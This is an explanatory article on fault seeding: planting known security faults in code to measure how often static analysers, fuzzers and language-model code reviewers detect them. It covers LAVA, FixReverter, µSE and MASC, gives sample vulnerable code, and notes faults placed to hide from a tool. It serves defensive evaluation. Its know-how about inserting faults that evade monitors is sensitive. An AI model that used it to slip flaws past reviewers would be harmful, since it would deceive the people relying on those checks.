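# Planting known faults in code to test whether safety monitors detect them

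## What it means to plant faults, and why it is done

Planting faults, also called fault seeding, error seeding or bebugging, is a way to test anything that examines code for mistakes. An experimenter puts a fault into working code, records where it is and what it does, and gives the code to a reviewer who has not seen the record. Repeating this many times shows what share of the planted faults the reviewer finds. The reviewer may be a person, a test suite, a static analyser (which examines code without running it), a fuzzer (which runs code on very many generated inputs) or a large language model. Any of these can be called a *monitor* when the faults it looks for make code unsafe.

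Suppose a web application stores invoices, and each customer may read only their own. The handler, the piece of code that answers a request for an invoice, might look like this:

```python
def get_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != request.user.id:
        return error(403)
    return render(invoice)
```

The third and fourth lines compare the invoice's owner with the person who sent the request, and refuse the request if the two differ. Now delete them:

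```python
def get_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    return render(invoice)
```

The shorter version still runs and passes every test in which customers ask for their own invoices. But a customer who asks for somebody else's invoice now gets it. The handler has a *vulnerability*, a fault that someone can exploit to break a program's security.

The experimenter gives the shorter version to a monitor, such as a language model instructed to report any security problem. The missing check is a *planted fault*, and the working application around it is the *host code*. If a developer had forgotten to write the check, the same gap would be a *natural fault*. The two faults might look identical in the code, but the experimenter deleted the lines herself, so she has a record of which fault is present and where. That record is the *ground truth*, and she marks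 the monitor's answer against it.

She learns very little from one answer. Say she prepares 100 handlers, each with its ownership check missing, and the monitor reports the missing check in 70 of them. Its *detection rate*, which statisticians also call sensitivity or recall, is 70%. But a monitor that wrote "missing ownership check" under every handler would score 100%, so she also submits the 100 original handlers, called *paired controls*, under the same instructions. If the monitor flags 20 of them, its *false-alarm rate* is 20%. She could have measured false alarms on any sound code, but pairing also helps her identify reports that the planted fault didn't prompt. The two versions differ by only two lines, so if the monitor reports the same problem in both, the absence of those lines cannot have prompted the report.

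The experimenter's ground truth is incomplete because she knows about the fault she planted but not about natural faults already in the host code. *EvilCoder* (2020), which presents a tool for automatically turning existing code into vulnerable code, therefore treats the inserted bugs as a lower bound on what there is to find. In *Magma* (2020), a benchmark that tests fuzzers on real programs with bugs put into them, a fuzzer sometimes crashes a program through an unrecorded bug. Magma leaves such crashes out of its scores, and its developers can trace the cause by hand and add the bug to the benchmark. Similarly, an alarm on a paired control may be counted as false when it correctly reports something the experimenter overlooked.

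### Why not just count what a monitor finds in real code?

Suppose a monitor reports 30 faults in a company's code, and the developers confirm 24 of them. The developers now know that four in five reports were right, but not how many faults the monitor missed, because the 24 could be nearly all the faults in the code or a small fraction of them. Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of faults, which nobody knows for real code of any significant size. Anyone with a reliable way to list every fault would use it instead of the monitor.

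Whether a bug-finding tool finds 10 bugs or 100, its users cannot tell how many it missed. NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* gives this as the motive for LAVA (Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), a system that researchers at New York University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Northeastern University built to insert vulnerabilities into source code in very large numbers. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of LAVA's creators, said that "the only way" to judge such a tool is to decide for oneself how many bugs the code contains. The popular tools the team tried found about 2% of the planted vulnerabilities. That figure may not hold for other kinds of bugs, but the team could not have calculated a detection rate by running the same tools on unaltered programs.

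Researchers also test monitors on natural faults that developers have already found and repaired, by running the monitor on the version of the code from before the repair. This provides real evidence, but it has weaknesses. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) points out that faults gathered from real software come with ground truth of uneven quality, and some come without proof that the fault exists, which limits their use for comparing the recall of static analysers. (The paper introduces a planting tool, Bug-Injector, so the comparison is not disinterested, but the complaint seems fair.) Such a collection also leaves out the faults that nobody has found yet, which are the ones a new monitor would be most useful for detecting.

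Planting new faults also avoids testing a tool on bugs it has already seen. NYU Tandon says it makes new bugs because existing bug finders would easily catch known ones, which would skew the results. *EvilCoder* similarly argues that freshly generated test code stops a tool from doing well by memorising the bug database. The worry is greater for a language model, because its training text may well include a public description of an old vulnerability together with its patch. A newly planted fault is not in any training text, although the host code around it may be.

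Researchers also plant faults because security vulnerabilities with known locations are scarce, as *EvilCoder* notes. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) finds a "surprising dearth" of collections with ground truth after decades of research on bug detection. It examines three artificial collections created to fill this gap. LAVA-M and Rode0day (a recurring bug-finding contest) use automatically inserted bugs, while security experts devised the bugs in the Cyber Grand Challenge programs.

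Planting faults also lets an experimenter compare very different monitors on the same task. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes an experiment that Warren Anderson carried out in 2004 on a spreadsheet, whose formulas amount to a simple kind of program. Anderson planted 15 errors in it, ran 11 static analysis tools over it and had 65 people inspect it by hand. On average, the people found 37% of the errors and the tools 27%, but the results varied by type of error. The detection rate for a number stored as text was 82% for the tools and 15% for the people, while for a formula that left out a variable it was 18% for the tools and 58% for the people. If Anderson had planted more errors of the first type and fewer of the second, the tools would have had the higher average.

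### Radar operators and seeded errors

Gerald Weinberg proposed planting faults in code in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, a book that the IEEE Computer Society's *Gerald M. Weinberg* (1995) dates to 1971. He took the idea from SAGE, the American air-defence system, whose radar operators watched their screens for eight hours at a stretch for unidentified aircraft that hardly ever appeared. Tests had shown that the operators needed a certain number of artificial signals to stay alert. Because the system generated those signals, it could also measure how well each operator was doing.

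Weinberg wanted the same for programmers. A system would introduce random errors into a program, record their place and nature, and hide the record from the programmer who had to find them. His purpose was largely psychological. He thought programmers were overconfident about their work, and under this scheme a programmer would know that his program contained errors and that he had not put them there. Weinberg also suggested using the rate at which a programmer removed the planted errors to estimate the rate at which he was removing the real ones. He admitted that nobody could simulate a real bug as well as a radar system could simulate a real aircraft.

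Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, used seeded errors for a different purpose, to estimate how many errors a program still contained. In his method, as Aurigemma and Panko describe it, one member of a testing team seeds the program and another searches it. The team then uses the share of seeded errors found to estimate, by simple proportion, how many unseeded ones remain. Later writers usually cite a 1972 IBM report for this. *Publications of H.D. Mills*, a list of his papers that the University of Tennessee put online in 2017, dates "On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs", an IBM technical report, to July 1970. If the list is right, Mills had written up the idea before Weinberg's book came out.

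Mills used planted faults to measure the program, based on what a searcher found, while Weinberg used them partly to measure the searcher. Tests of monitors follow Weinberg, though the searcher is often a tool or a model instead of a programmer. Later in the 1970s, researchers also began making small deliberate changes to a program to judge whether its test suite was thorough enough to detect them. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, credits this third use to Hamlet and, independently, to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward.

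### Fault injection in the other sense

The term "fault injection" is used inconsistently. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for tracing a failure back to the responsible code, distinguishes seeded faults, which people insert intentionally, from real faults, which occur naturally during development. It gives "fault injection" as another name for seeding. Many engineers instead use the term for disturbing a running system to learn whether it can carry on. *Fault-Based Testing* describes hardware examples, in which engineers force a pin on a chip to a constant 0 or 1, expose a running system to heavy-ion radiation, or use software to corrupt the system's state. Software teams do something comparable when they cut a network connection or exhaust a server's memory to see how the service responds.

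In the invoice application, a test of this second kind might make the database stop answering halfway through a request. This tests the handler, which passes if it returns a sensible error message and recovers once the database is back. Planting a fault tests the monitor instead, so how well the handler copes is irrelevant. A handler without its ownership check still delivers the wrong customer's invoice promptly and in the correct format, and it could pass any number of database outage tests without anyone noticing that the check was missing.

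### What wider claims have to assume

The monitor reported 70 of the 100 missing ownership checks, which shows how it did on those 100 handlers without any assumptions about other faults. That is enough for some purposes, such as confirming that a new version of a team's review tool still catches what the old version caught. Usually, though, people want to know how well the monitor will detect faults that nobody planted. To predict that from the result, they have to assume that planted faults are about as easy to find as natural ones.

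According to a 1981 report from the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), Mills's estimate requires that the seeded and original errors share the same statistical properties and that neither the seeding nor the testing be biased. The estimate then assumes that about the same proportion of each group goes undetected. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on testing computer-vision models, states the assumption in terms of difficulty, with the faults that testers introduce being as hard to detect as the ones already in the program. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* lists equal difficulty among three assumptions behind the method's claimed effectiveness.

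*Fault-Based Testing* explains the problem by comparing it to counting fish. Suppose a wildlife service wants to know how many chub live in a lake. Its staff tag 1,000 chub and release them. Over the following weeks, fishermen catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones. They have caught one in twenty of the tagged chub, so the 300 should be about one in twenty of the untagged chub, which makes roughly 6,000. This estimate works because tagged and untagged chub are about equally easy to catch. Tagged chub can't be used to estimate the number of trout in the lake unless trout are as easy to catch as chub, or the difference is known. Likewise, planted faults can be used to estimate the number of natural faults only if both kinds are equally easy to detect, or if the difference is known.

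The wildlife service can go back and tag some trout, but software testers have no such remedy, because once somebody has found a natural fault, everyone on the project can know about it and it cannot go back among the unknown ones. The chapter also warns that the calculation loses its justification if the fishermen use bait that only chub like, or if testers design their test cases to catch the particular faults they have seeded. For a language-model reviewer, the equivalent of bait would be an instruction to look for missing ownership checks in an experiment where every planted fault is a missing ownership check.

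If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a detection rate of 70% overstates how well the monitor works, and a team that relies on it will release more vulnerable code than it expects. If planted faults are harder to find, the rate understates how well the monitor works. Choosing between two monitors doesn't require accurate scores, only that the monitor that finds more planted faults also finds more natural ones. That is still an assumption about how the two kinds of fault compare, and in Anderson's spreadsheet the winner changed with the kind of error.

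## Choosing the question, the code and the mix of faults

Anderson could have changed which side won by planting different errors, so an experimenter has to decide what she wants to know before choosing what to plant. She might ask roughly four questions, each with stricter requirements for the faults than the last.

An evaluator may only want to know whether the monitor works at all. For example, a team that has just connected a language-model reviewer to its repository may want to be sure that the code reaches the reviewer and the warnings reach the developers. A few blatant faults, such as a password written into the source code, are enough for this. If no warning comes back, something is broken. The faults can be easier to detect than any a real developer would write, because passing this test shows only that the monitor basically works.

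If a tester wants to know which kinds of fault the monitor misses, each planted fault has to be real and of a kind the monitor ought to catch, but it can be rare or odd-looking.

An experimenter who wants to know which of two monitors is better needs planted faults that rank them as natural faults would and are hard enough to separate them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight frontier models 265 code changes that had left vulnerabilities in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Seven of the eight models caught at least nine in ten of the easy faults, which nearly all the other models found. On the contested faults, which few of the other models found, the best four models caught about half and the other four at most one in five. An experimenter who had used only the easy faults would have thought seven of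 the models about equally good. These faults were natural, but the same problem arises with planted ones.

The hardest question to answer is what share of real faults the monitor will catch. To answer it, the planted faults have to match real ones in kind, difficulty and surrounding code, or the experimenter has to know how they differ and correct for it.

### Looking for blind spots

Two studies of static analysers show that experimenters can learn a lot from atypical faults. Bonett, Kafle and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation*, tested tools that look for data leaks in Android apps, where an app reads something private and sends it somewhere exposed. Their system, µSE, planted code that read the phone's time zone and wrote it to the device log. Few people would worry about that leak, but FlowDroid, the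 most prominent of the tools, should have reported it, because the list of private sources and exposed destinations it came with included both the time zone and the log.

µSE varied where the leaks were placed. It put them at the start of every method and inside callbacks, which are pieces of code that Android runs when something happens, such as a button press. It also split leaks, so that one callback read the value and another wrote it out. The team planted 7,584 leaks in seven open-source apps, ran the apps automatically, and threw out every leak that they didn't see executing, which left 2,026. FlowDroid missed 987 of them (48.7%), a tool called Argus missed 1,480 (73.1%) and DroidSafe missed 83 (4.1%).

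Those percentages don't measure miss rates for real apps. A tool that can't follow one feature of Android misses every leak planted in that feature, and µSE's placement rules determine how many there are. Bonett and colleagues used the misses to look for flaws in FlowDroid. They took leaks that FlowDroid had missed, worked out which sequence of calls caused the miss, rebuilt that sequence in a tiny app, and checked that it missed the leak there too. They found 13 flaws that neither FlowDroid's paper nor its documentation mentioned. One was that FlowDroid mishandled fragments, a user-interface component that over 90% of the top Android apps used.

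The team then ran the tiny apps through six other tools. IccTA and DidFail, which build directly on FlowDroid, had all 13 flaws. Some of the others had far fewer, but the team warned against concluding that FlowDroid was the weaker tool. They had searched in depth only among FlowDroid's misses, so the 13 flaws were bound to be ones that FlowDroid had. A later paper on the system, *μSE* (Ami, Kafle and colleagues, 2021), reports a total of 25 undocumented flaws in such tools.

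Members of the same group built a similar system, MASC, to test tools that detect misused cryptography. A typical misuse is encrypting data with DES, an obsolete and insecure cipher. In Java a programmer can request it by writing either "DES" or "des", and one of the tools, CryptoGuard, missed the lower-case version. In *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021) collected 105 kinds of misuse from two decades of papers and tool documentation, chose 19 of them, and wrote 12 rules for expressing a misuse in different ways. They planted 20,303 misuses in 13 Android apps and four parts of a large Java project, then ran nine detectors, which missed 7,540 on average. From a random 350 of the misses, the team identified 19 flaws in the detectors, counting a miss as a flaw only if the tool was documented as detecting that misuse. Some flaws occurred in several tools, making 76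 instances in all. In 45 of those, the tool caught the plain form of the misuse and missed only a variant.

None of this requires representative faults. If a tool's documentation claims that it detects DES, a single real use that it misses because the name is in lower case refutes the claim, even if few developers write it that way. But the result supports no wider claim. Ami and colleagues say that their results show gaps in individual tools and "not comparative advantages".

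How often a misuse occurs in real code does matter when deciding whether to repair a tool that misses it, though toolmakers disagreed about this. Xanitizer's designers wanted to catch whatever they could feasibly compute, common or not, while the maintainers of GitHub's analyser wanted to see a pattern often in real code before changing anything. The MASC team searched public code and found misuses similar to those behind 17 of the 19 flaws, so the odd-looking cases do occur, but the search doesn't show how often.

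A language-model reviewer may miss a fault on one run and report it on the next, whereas FlowDroid normally gives the same answer each time. One miss by a language model is therefore not enough to show that it has a blind spot.

### What the monitor gets to see

A monitor that sees only the invoice handler cannot tell whether it is safe. Without its two lines, `get_invoice` looks unsafe, but an application can also check permissions before the handler runs, which would make the handler safe without them. The experimenter who has to label the function cannot tell from the function alone either. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that objects to function-level labels in general because whether a function is vulnerable usually depends on the code that calls it. Single functions are easy to prepare, though, and may be good enough for testing whether a monitor recognises DES.

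A proposed change is closer to what reviewers in a software team see. Yang and colleagues gave each model the diff (the lines added and removed), the commit message and the whole repository, and limited each change to 30 files and 2,000 changed lines. Models need the repository because a fault can depend on code that the diff doesn't show. In one case, from a program called Wasmtime, the change made one part of the program expect a different kind of index into a table, but a caller that the change did not touch still passed the old kind.

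The experimenter must also consider how the fault looks in the diff. If she deletes the ownership check from an existing handler, the diff shows the deleted lines, and the reviewer only has to ask why somebody removed them. A developer who forgets the check in a new handler leaves no such clue, so adding a new handler without the check is a fairer test. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) builds some of its cases by keeping a real security patch but leaving out one of its protective steps, so that the change resembles an incomplete repair. Yang and colleagues object to building changes from later repairs, because the diff then centres on the repaired code. They instead use the historical changes that introduced the vulnerabilities, and accept whatever mix of faults those changes contain.

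The experimenter can also give the monitor a repository without singling out a change to review. This suits a monitor that audits finished software. But the monitor then has to choose where to look, and when it misses a fault, it may have misjudged the code or never opened the file.

Planting faults in public code is convenient and lets other people repeat the experiment. But a language model trained on that code might flag a function because two lines are missing from the version it memorized, without working out what those lines did. That would raise its score on planted faults but not on new code. Yang and colleagues used public projects, removed the Git history and blocked network access except to the model provider, so that no agent could look up the later fix. Those precautions can't remove what a model has already memorized. A team that wants to know how well a monitor works on its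 own private code should plant faults there, though outsiders won't be able to check the result.

Evaluators also choose where in the host code to plant a fault. MASC put some misuses in a bare template app. It put others next to existing similar calls, to imitate a well-meaning developer, and others everywhere the code would still compile, to imitate someone trying to hide a misuse from the tool.

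### How many faults, and how much sound code

Bonett and colleagues packed their 7,584 leaks into 21 modified apps because the analysers were too slow to run once per leak. That is reasonable for a static analyser, which applies the same rules however many leaks it has already reported. But a person or a language model might stop after two or three good findings, or take the first fault as a hint about the rest (an experiment with several faults per file is described below). Planting one fault per sample requires more reviews but avoids both problems.

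The share of sound samples affects how often the monitor's alarms are right. The invoice experiment had 100 faulty handlers and 100 sound ones. The monitor flagged 70 of the faulty handlers and 20 of the sound ones, so 70 of its 90 alarms were right. If the same monitor reviewed 10,000 changes, of which only 100 were faulty, it would flag 70 faulty changes and 1,980 sound ones at the same rates, so about one alarm in 29 would be right.

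The natural share of faulty changes varies widely. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted and nobody discussed, found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. Some of these may still be faulty, because a change that adds one vulnerability and removes another also counts as no net change. DryRun, a security company, had AI agents build two applications from scratch and reported at least one vulnerability in 26 of their 30 pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026).

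That range is too wide to suggest a natural share of faulty samples to copy. If the monitor reviews each sample afresh, the experimenter can make about half of them faulty, which measures both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate well. She can then calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct at the share of faults she expects in her own code. But people who review many samples in a row may, like the SAGE radar operators, lose their alertness when faults are rare, and a test with half its samples faulty would not reproduce that effect.

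### Which kinds of fault

*The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, a 2026 report by Theori, another security company, covers 27 small applications that models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote from scratch, and one large content-management system that AI had rewritten. Of the 434 findings, 93 (21%) were resource exhaustion, such as a missing limit on how many requests a user may send, and 88 (20%) gave users access to things they had no permission for. The two injection classes, in which a program treats an attacker's input as part of a command, a database query or a web page, together made up 44 (10%). Injection faults are common in security tutorials, and Theori had expected to find plenty of them in code written by AI agents. Exposed secrets, such as a default signing key that lets an attacker forge a login, accounted for 11 of the 23 critical findings in the small applications.

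So a test set built from the tutorials would have been a poor match for this code. But even Theori's own mix differed between applications. Permission faults rose from 11% of findings in the small applications to 28% in the large one, while resource exhaustion fell from 36% to 9%. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, offered an explanation in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. He said models now handle faults that are visible in one line and can be fixed in one line, but struggle with those that require an understanding of the whole system, such as how many requests it is likely to receive. The study included only one large application, so size may not be the real reason for the shift.

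DryRun's results look similar. Its three agents produced 143 issues, and all three left broken access control in both applications. Every codebase contained code for limiting requests, but no agent connected it to the application. All three agents also left a default signing key in the source of one application.

Both companies scanned with security products they sell, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results, and the mix leaves out faults that their scanners can't detect. Theori's report is also inconsistent about its evidence. It claims in its description of the method that the team proved all 434 findings exploitable, but lists them in its caveats as "not exploit-proven".

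Studies by researchers who don't sell scanners found a different mix of weaknesses. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) applied Semgrep, a static analyser, to 675 pull requests. The most common weakness was another form of resource exhaustion: inefficient regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns that can take so long on certain inputs that the server stops responding. Command and SQL injection were also frequent. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) examined AI-written repairs to real software projects. One group of patches had 39 cases of eval injection (running outside text as program code), 17 of unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) and 14 of path traversal (letting a user reach files outside the intended folder), but only seven hard-coded passwords or other credentials.

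Part of the disagreement probably comes from the detectors. A static analyser that searches for suspicious patterns will find a slow regular expression much more easily than a missing ownership check. The code also differs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, used a classifier to identify AI-generated code in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and found it mostly in tests, documentation and routine connecting code. People still wrote most of the core logic and the security-critical configuration. An agent working on such a project has few chances to leave a default key in the login system, whereas DryRun's and Theori's agents wrote whole applications.

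The faults in AI-generated code also vary with the web framework, the programming language and the AI tool. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web application and attacked the results with 33 fixed exploit tests instead of using a scanner. The scores varied mostly with the web framework. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found 77 types of weakness in 861 vulnerable files on GitHub, and the mix differed by AI tool and programming language.

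So no published mix of faults is safe to copy. For web applications that agents write from start to finish, the mix should include far more access control and resource exhaustion faults than a tutorial would. The independent studies justify keeping injection faults too. A team with records of its own past faults should start from those, even though they are incomplete.

### A specification for a pull-request reviewer

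Suppose the company behind the invoice application has agents write most of its code. It wants to know which kinds of fault its language-model reviewer misses in pull requests, and whether a new version of the reviewer does better. A reasonable test might contain the following.

| Kind of fault | What to plant | Faulty changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 20 missing ownership checks; 20 checks that cover ordinary requests but not live connections; 20 managers who can edit another department's records | 60 | 60 |
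| Resource exhaustion | 15 request limits written but never connected; 15 lists with no maximum length; 10 slow regular expressions | 40 | 40 |
| Exposed secrets | 15 default signing keys; 15 passwords in the source code | 30 | 30 |
| Injection | 10 database queries; 10 system commands; 10 uses of eval | 30 | 30 |
| Files and data | 10 path traversals; 10 unsafe deserialisations | 20 | 20 |
| Trust in the browser | 20 invoice totals that the server accepts without checking | 20 | 20 |
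| None | Ordinary merged changes with no known fault | 0 | 100 |
| Total | | 200 | 300 |

Each faulty pull request adds a working feature with one planted fault, and its paired control adds the same feature without the fault. The reviewer sees the diff, the description and the repository with its Git history removed. It reviews every change in a fresh session so that it can't compare the faulty request with its control. The limits of 30 files and 2,000 changed lines are also suitable here. Both versions of the reviewer get the same 500 changes.

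The test includes 100 ordinary changes because the paired controls are unusual. The controls contain many permission checks, keys and database queries, so a reviewer may raise more false alarms on them than on a change to the page layout. The company should report the two false-alarm rates separately. Someone also has to read the alarms on ordinary changes before counting them as false.

Each kind has at least 20 faults, so one lucky find changes its detection rate by at most five percentage points. The counts only loosely follow the evidence on AI-written code, and they don't estimate how often each kind occurs in the company's own repository. A reviewer that caught everything except the access-control and resource-exhaustion faults would score 50% overall, which would overstate its detection rate on an application where most faults are of those two kinds. The company should therefore read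 the results row by row, and weight them by how often each kind occurs in its own code before using them to make predictions about that code.

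## Ways of making planted faults

The specification for the invoice application lists 200 faults, which experimenters can make in several ways. They can apply small editing rules, add code that corrupts memory on a chosen input, undo a repair, or have a language model or an expert write the fault. These methods differ in cost, in the kinds of fault they can produce, and in how often an attempt produces a fault at all. With several of them, most attempts produce no fault.

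### Mutation

A mutation tool copies a program and makes one small change to the copy, which is then called a mutant. The tool has a list of rules, such as "reverse a comparison" or "delete a statement". It finds every place where a rule applies and writes one mutant for each. From the line of the invoice handler that checks ownership, it could make these:

```python
if invoice.owner_id != request.user.id:    # original
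if invoice.owner_id == request.user.id:    # comparison reversed
if True:                                   # condition always true
if False:                                  # condition always false
```

Reversing the comparison locks customers out of their own invoices and lets them read everyone else's, so the simplest test exposes it. `if True` refuses every request, so it doesn't create a vulnerability. Only `if False` creates the fault the experimenter wants, because it has the same effect as deleting the check.

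Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, credits his adviser Richard Lipton with originating the idea of mutation analysis. A tester judges a test suite by running it on each mutant. The suite detects a mutant if any test gives a different result than it gave on the original program. Undetected mutants point to gaps in the tests.

Two hypotheses explain why a tester might learn about real mistakes from such small edits. The first is that programmers write programs that are nearly correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, start from a program P and the function f it should compute. The tester wants a finite set of inputs D such that if P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P is correct on all inputs. No set D can do this for every program, because a program could be right on all of D and wrong elsewhere. The paper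 therefore considers only programs by a competent programmer who understood the task well. If such a program is wrong, it is "close" to a correct one, so the tester mainly has to rule out the program's near neighbours, which include its mutants.

The second hypothesis is that tests that uncover simple errors are often also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) called this the coupling effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection*.

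Neither hypothesis applies easily to a reviewer who reads code. The coupling effect is about test data, and a faulty calculation will often give a wrong answer when a test runs it, whether the fault comes from one edit or three. But a reviewer who can spot a reversed comparison may still miss that a new feature lacks a permission check it needs.

Mutation is cheap, since a tool can write thousands of mutants without help. The main expense is dealing with mutants that behave exactly like the original. For example, if `n` is never negative, these two loops do the same thing:

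```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
for (i = 0; i != n; i++)
```

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) estimates that these *equivalent mutants* usually make up around 10% to 15% of the mutants that rule-based tools generate. No program can identify all of them, so a person has to check the doubtful ones. Otherwise, a monitor that correctly passes an edit with no effect on the program's behavior is recorded as missing a fault.

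Other edits do too much damage. In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues replaced a length-limited string-copying function in the command shell bash with an unlimited one, and bash crashed immediately. They also pointed out that a tool making such edits cannot easily determine which input, if any, would trigger the fault.

Mutation can produce wrong operators, wrong constants and missing statements. With specialised rules like those in µSE and MASC, it can also produce any security mistake that someone can describe as a pattern. Mutation rules can delete an existing permission check, but they don't take account of the application's purpose, so they can't write a new feature that lacks a check or determine that a manager should not be able to edit another department's records.

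### LAVA

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues wanted each fault to come with an input that sets it off, as proof that it is real. They also wanted almost no other input to set it off, because anybody can find a fault that shows up on most inputs just by running the program. LAVA achieves both by tying each fault to a few bytes of the program's input. Take this C function:

```c
int copy_record(int kind, int note, char *src, char *dst, int len) {
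    int sum = note;
    if (kind != 7)
        return -1;
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        sum += src[i];
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    return sum;
}
```

Suppose `kind` comes from bytes 0 to 3 of an input file, `note` from bytes 4 to 7 and `len` from bytes 8 to 11. LAVA would plant a fault as follows.

1. It runs the program on an ordinary input file and gives each byte of the file a label. A *taint analysis* carries the labels along as the program copies and combines the bytes, so LAVA can trace any variable back to the bytes it came from.
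2. It measures how much calculation separates each variable from the input. This measure, the *taint compute number*, is 0 for `note`, a direct copy of its bytes. For `sum` it rises by one on every pass through the loop.
3. It measures the *liveness* of each input byte, meaning how many of the program's branches the byte has helped to decide. The bytes behind `kind` decide whether the function stops early, and those behind `len` decide whether the loop continues. The bytes behind `note` have decided nothing, so their liveness is 0.
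4. It selects values that score low on both measures. The paper calls them DUAs, for "dead, uncomplicated and available" data. Here `note` qualifies, because an experimenter could set it to any number and the program would still follow the same path.
5. It looks for an *attack point*, a later place in the run where a wrong value could do harm. The 2016 version uses the arguments of function calls. In this example it could use the call to `memcpy`, which copies `len` bytes from `src` to `dst`.
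6. It changes the attack point so that the value does harm only if it equals a chosen number:

```c
memcpy(dst + (note == 0x6c617661) * note, src, len);
```

7. It recompiles the program, writes the chosen number into the right four bytes of the input file, and runs the program on that file. It keeps the fault only if the program crashes with a memory error.

In C, a true comparison counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so for nearly every input the added term is 0 and the program behaves as before. But if `note` is 0x6c617661 ("lava" in ASCII), the program tries to write about 1.8 billion bytes past the right place.

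If the variable is no longer accessible at the attack point, LAVA adds code to store its value and fetch it later. In `file`, a utility that identifies file types, LAVA stored the value in one source file and used it in another.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues gave each of four programs a single input file, then tried 2,000 randomly chosen candidate faults in each. The last column below is the time per attempt divided by the share of attempts that worked.

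| Program | Lines of C | Candidate faults | Worked, out of 2,000 | Time per attempt | Time per working fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 10,809 | 17,518 | 774 (38.7%) | 16 seconds | 41 seconds |
| readelf | 21,052 | 276,367 | 1,064 (53.2%) | 354 seconds | 11 minutes |
| bash | 98,871 | 447,645 | 192 (9.6%) | 153 seconds | 27 minutes |
| tshark | 2,186,252 | 1,240,777 | 354 (17.7%) | 542 seconds | 51 minutes |

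Both measures helped predict success. About half the attempts worked when both scores were below 10, compared with 12% when the taint compute number was below 10 but liveness was 1,000 or more. The team estimated from these yields that testing every candidate would give almost 400,000 working faults. These faults would have been unevenly spread, though. The candidates in readelf involved only two of its 12 source files, because one input file exercises only part of a program.

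The team then tried two bug finders, whose names they withheld. One was a fuzzer, and the other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would send the program down a given path. In the first test, each of 69 faults had its own copy of `file`, and each tool had five hours per fault. The fuzzer found none of the 12 faults that only one exact four-byte number would trigger, but 79% of those that any of about two million numbers would trigger. An experimenter could therefore largely set this fuzzer's detection rate by choosing how many numbers trigger each fault.

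The figure of about 2% comes from the second test, LAVA-M, and depends heavily on how LAVA packed faults into one program. The test used four small Unix programs containing 2,265 planted faults, each requiring one exact number. Each tool had five hours per program. The fuzzer found 16 faults and the symbolic-execution tool found 27, for a combined total of 41, or 1.8%. But one program, `who`, contained 2,136 of the faults, and the tools found only 18 of those. In the other three programs they found 23 out of 129, or 18%. Many of the faults in `who` shared an attack point, and the symbolic-execution tool could find only one fault at each.

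As built, LAVA makes only buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for some data. Its creators expected the approach to extend to other memory faults, such as using memory after the program has released it, but not to logic errors, cryptographic flaws or side channels (information leaks through, for example, timing). LAVA also can't plant a missing ownership check, because that fault doesn't crash the program.

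LAVA is also poorly suited to monitors that read source code, because a comparison with 0x6c617661 looks suspicious even to someone who doesn't understand the memory error. Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) report in *FixReverter* a concern, shared by LAVA's creators, that fuzzers can easily game its regular pattern. panda-re's *LAVA* repository offers a ready-made container that can plant these faults in an already configured program with a single command.

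### Undoing a repair

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues considered another design, in which a tool would find paths that would be dangerous without a check and then remove the check. They thought the faults would be realistic, because programmers do forget checks, but expected the analysis to take too much computation. FixReverter does something similar with less computation by searching for code that resembles past security repairs.

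To find out what such repairs look like, Zhang and colleagues studied 814 vulnerabilities from the public CVE register and their repairs, spending ten minutes on each, or about 136 hours in all. They settled on three patterns, which covered 170 of the repairs. In simplified C, FixReverter undoes them like this:

```c
// Conditional abort: leave before using a bad pointer
if (header == NULL) continue;              // original
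if (0) continue;                           // planted fault

// Conditional execute: enter the block only with a good pointer
if (symbols != NULL && is_code) { ... }    // original
if (is_code) { ... }                       // planted fault

// Conditional assign: bring a bad value back into range
if (size > limit) size = limit;            // original
if (0) size = limit;                       // planted fault
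```

The condition `if (0)` is never true, so the line after it never runs. The first pattern was by far the most common and matched 155 repairs.

FixReverter found 28,005 places in ten programs where the code had a matching shape. It then used static analysis to test whether the program could reach each place and whether the variable in the check could later affect a memory access, which eliminated 71% of the places. Finally, it ran the programs on a few sample inputs and discarded 102 faults that caused immediate crashes, leaving 7,910.

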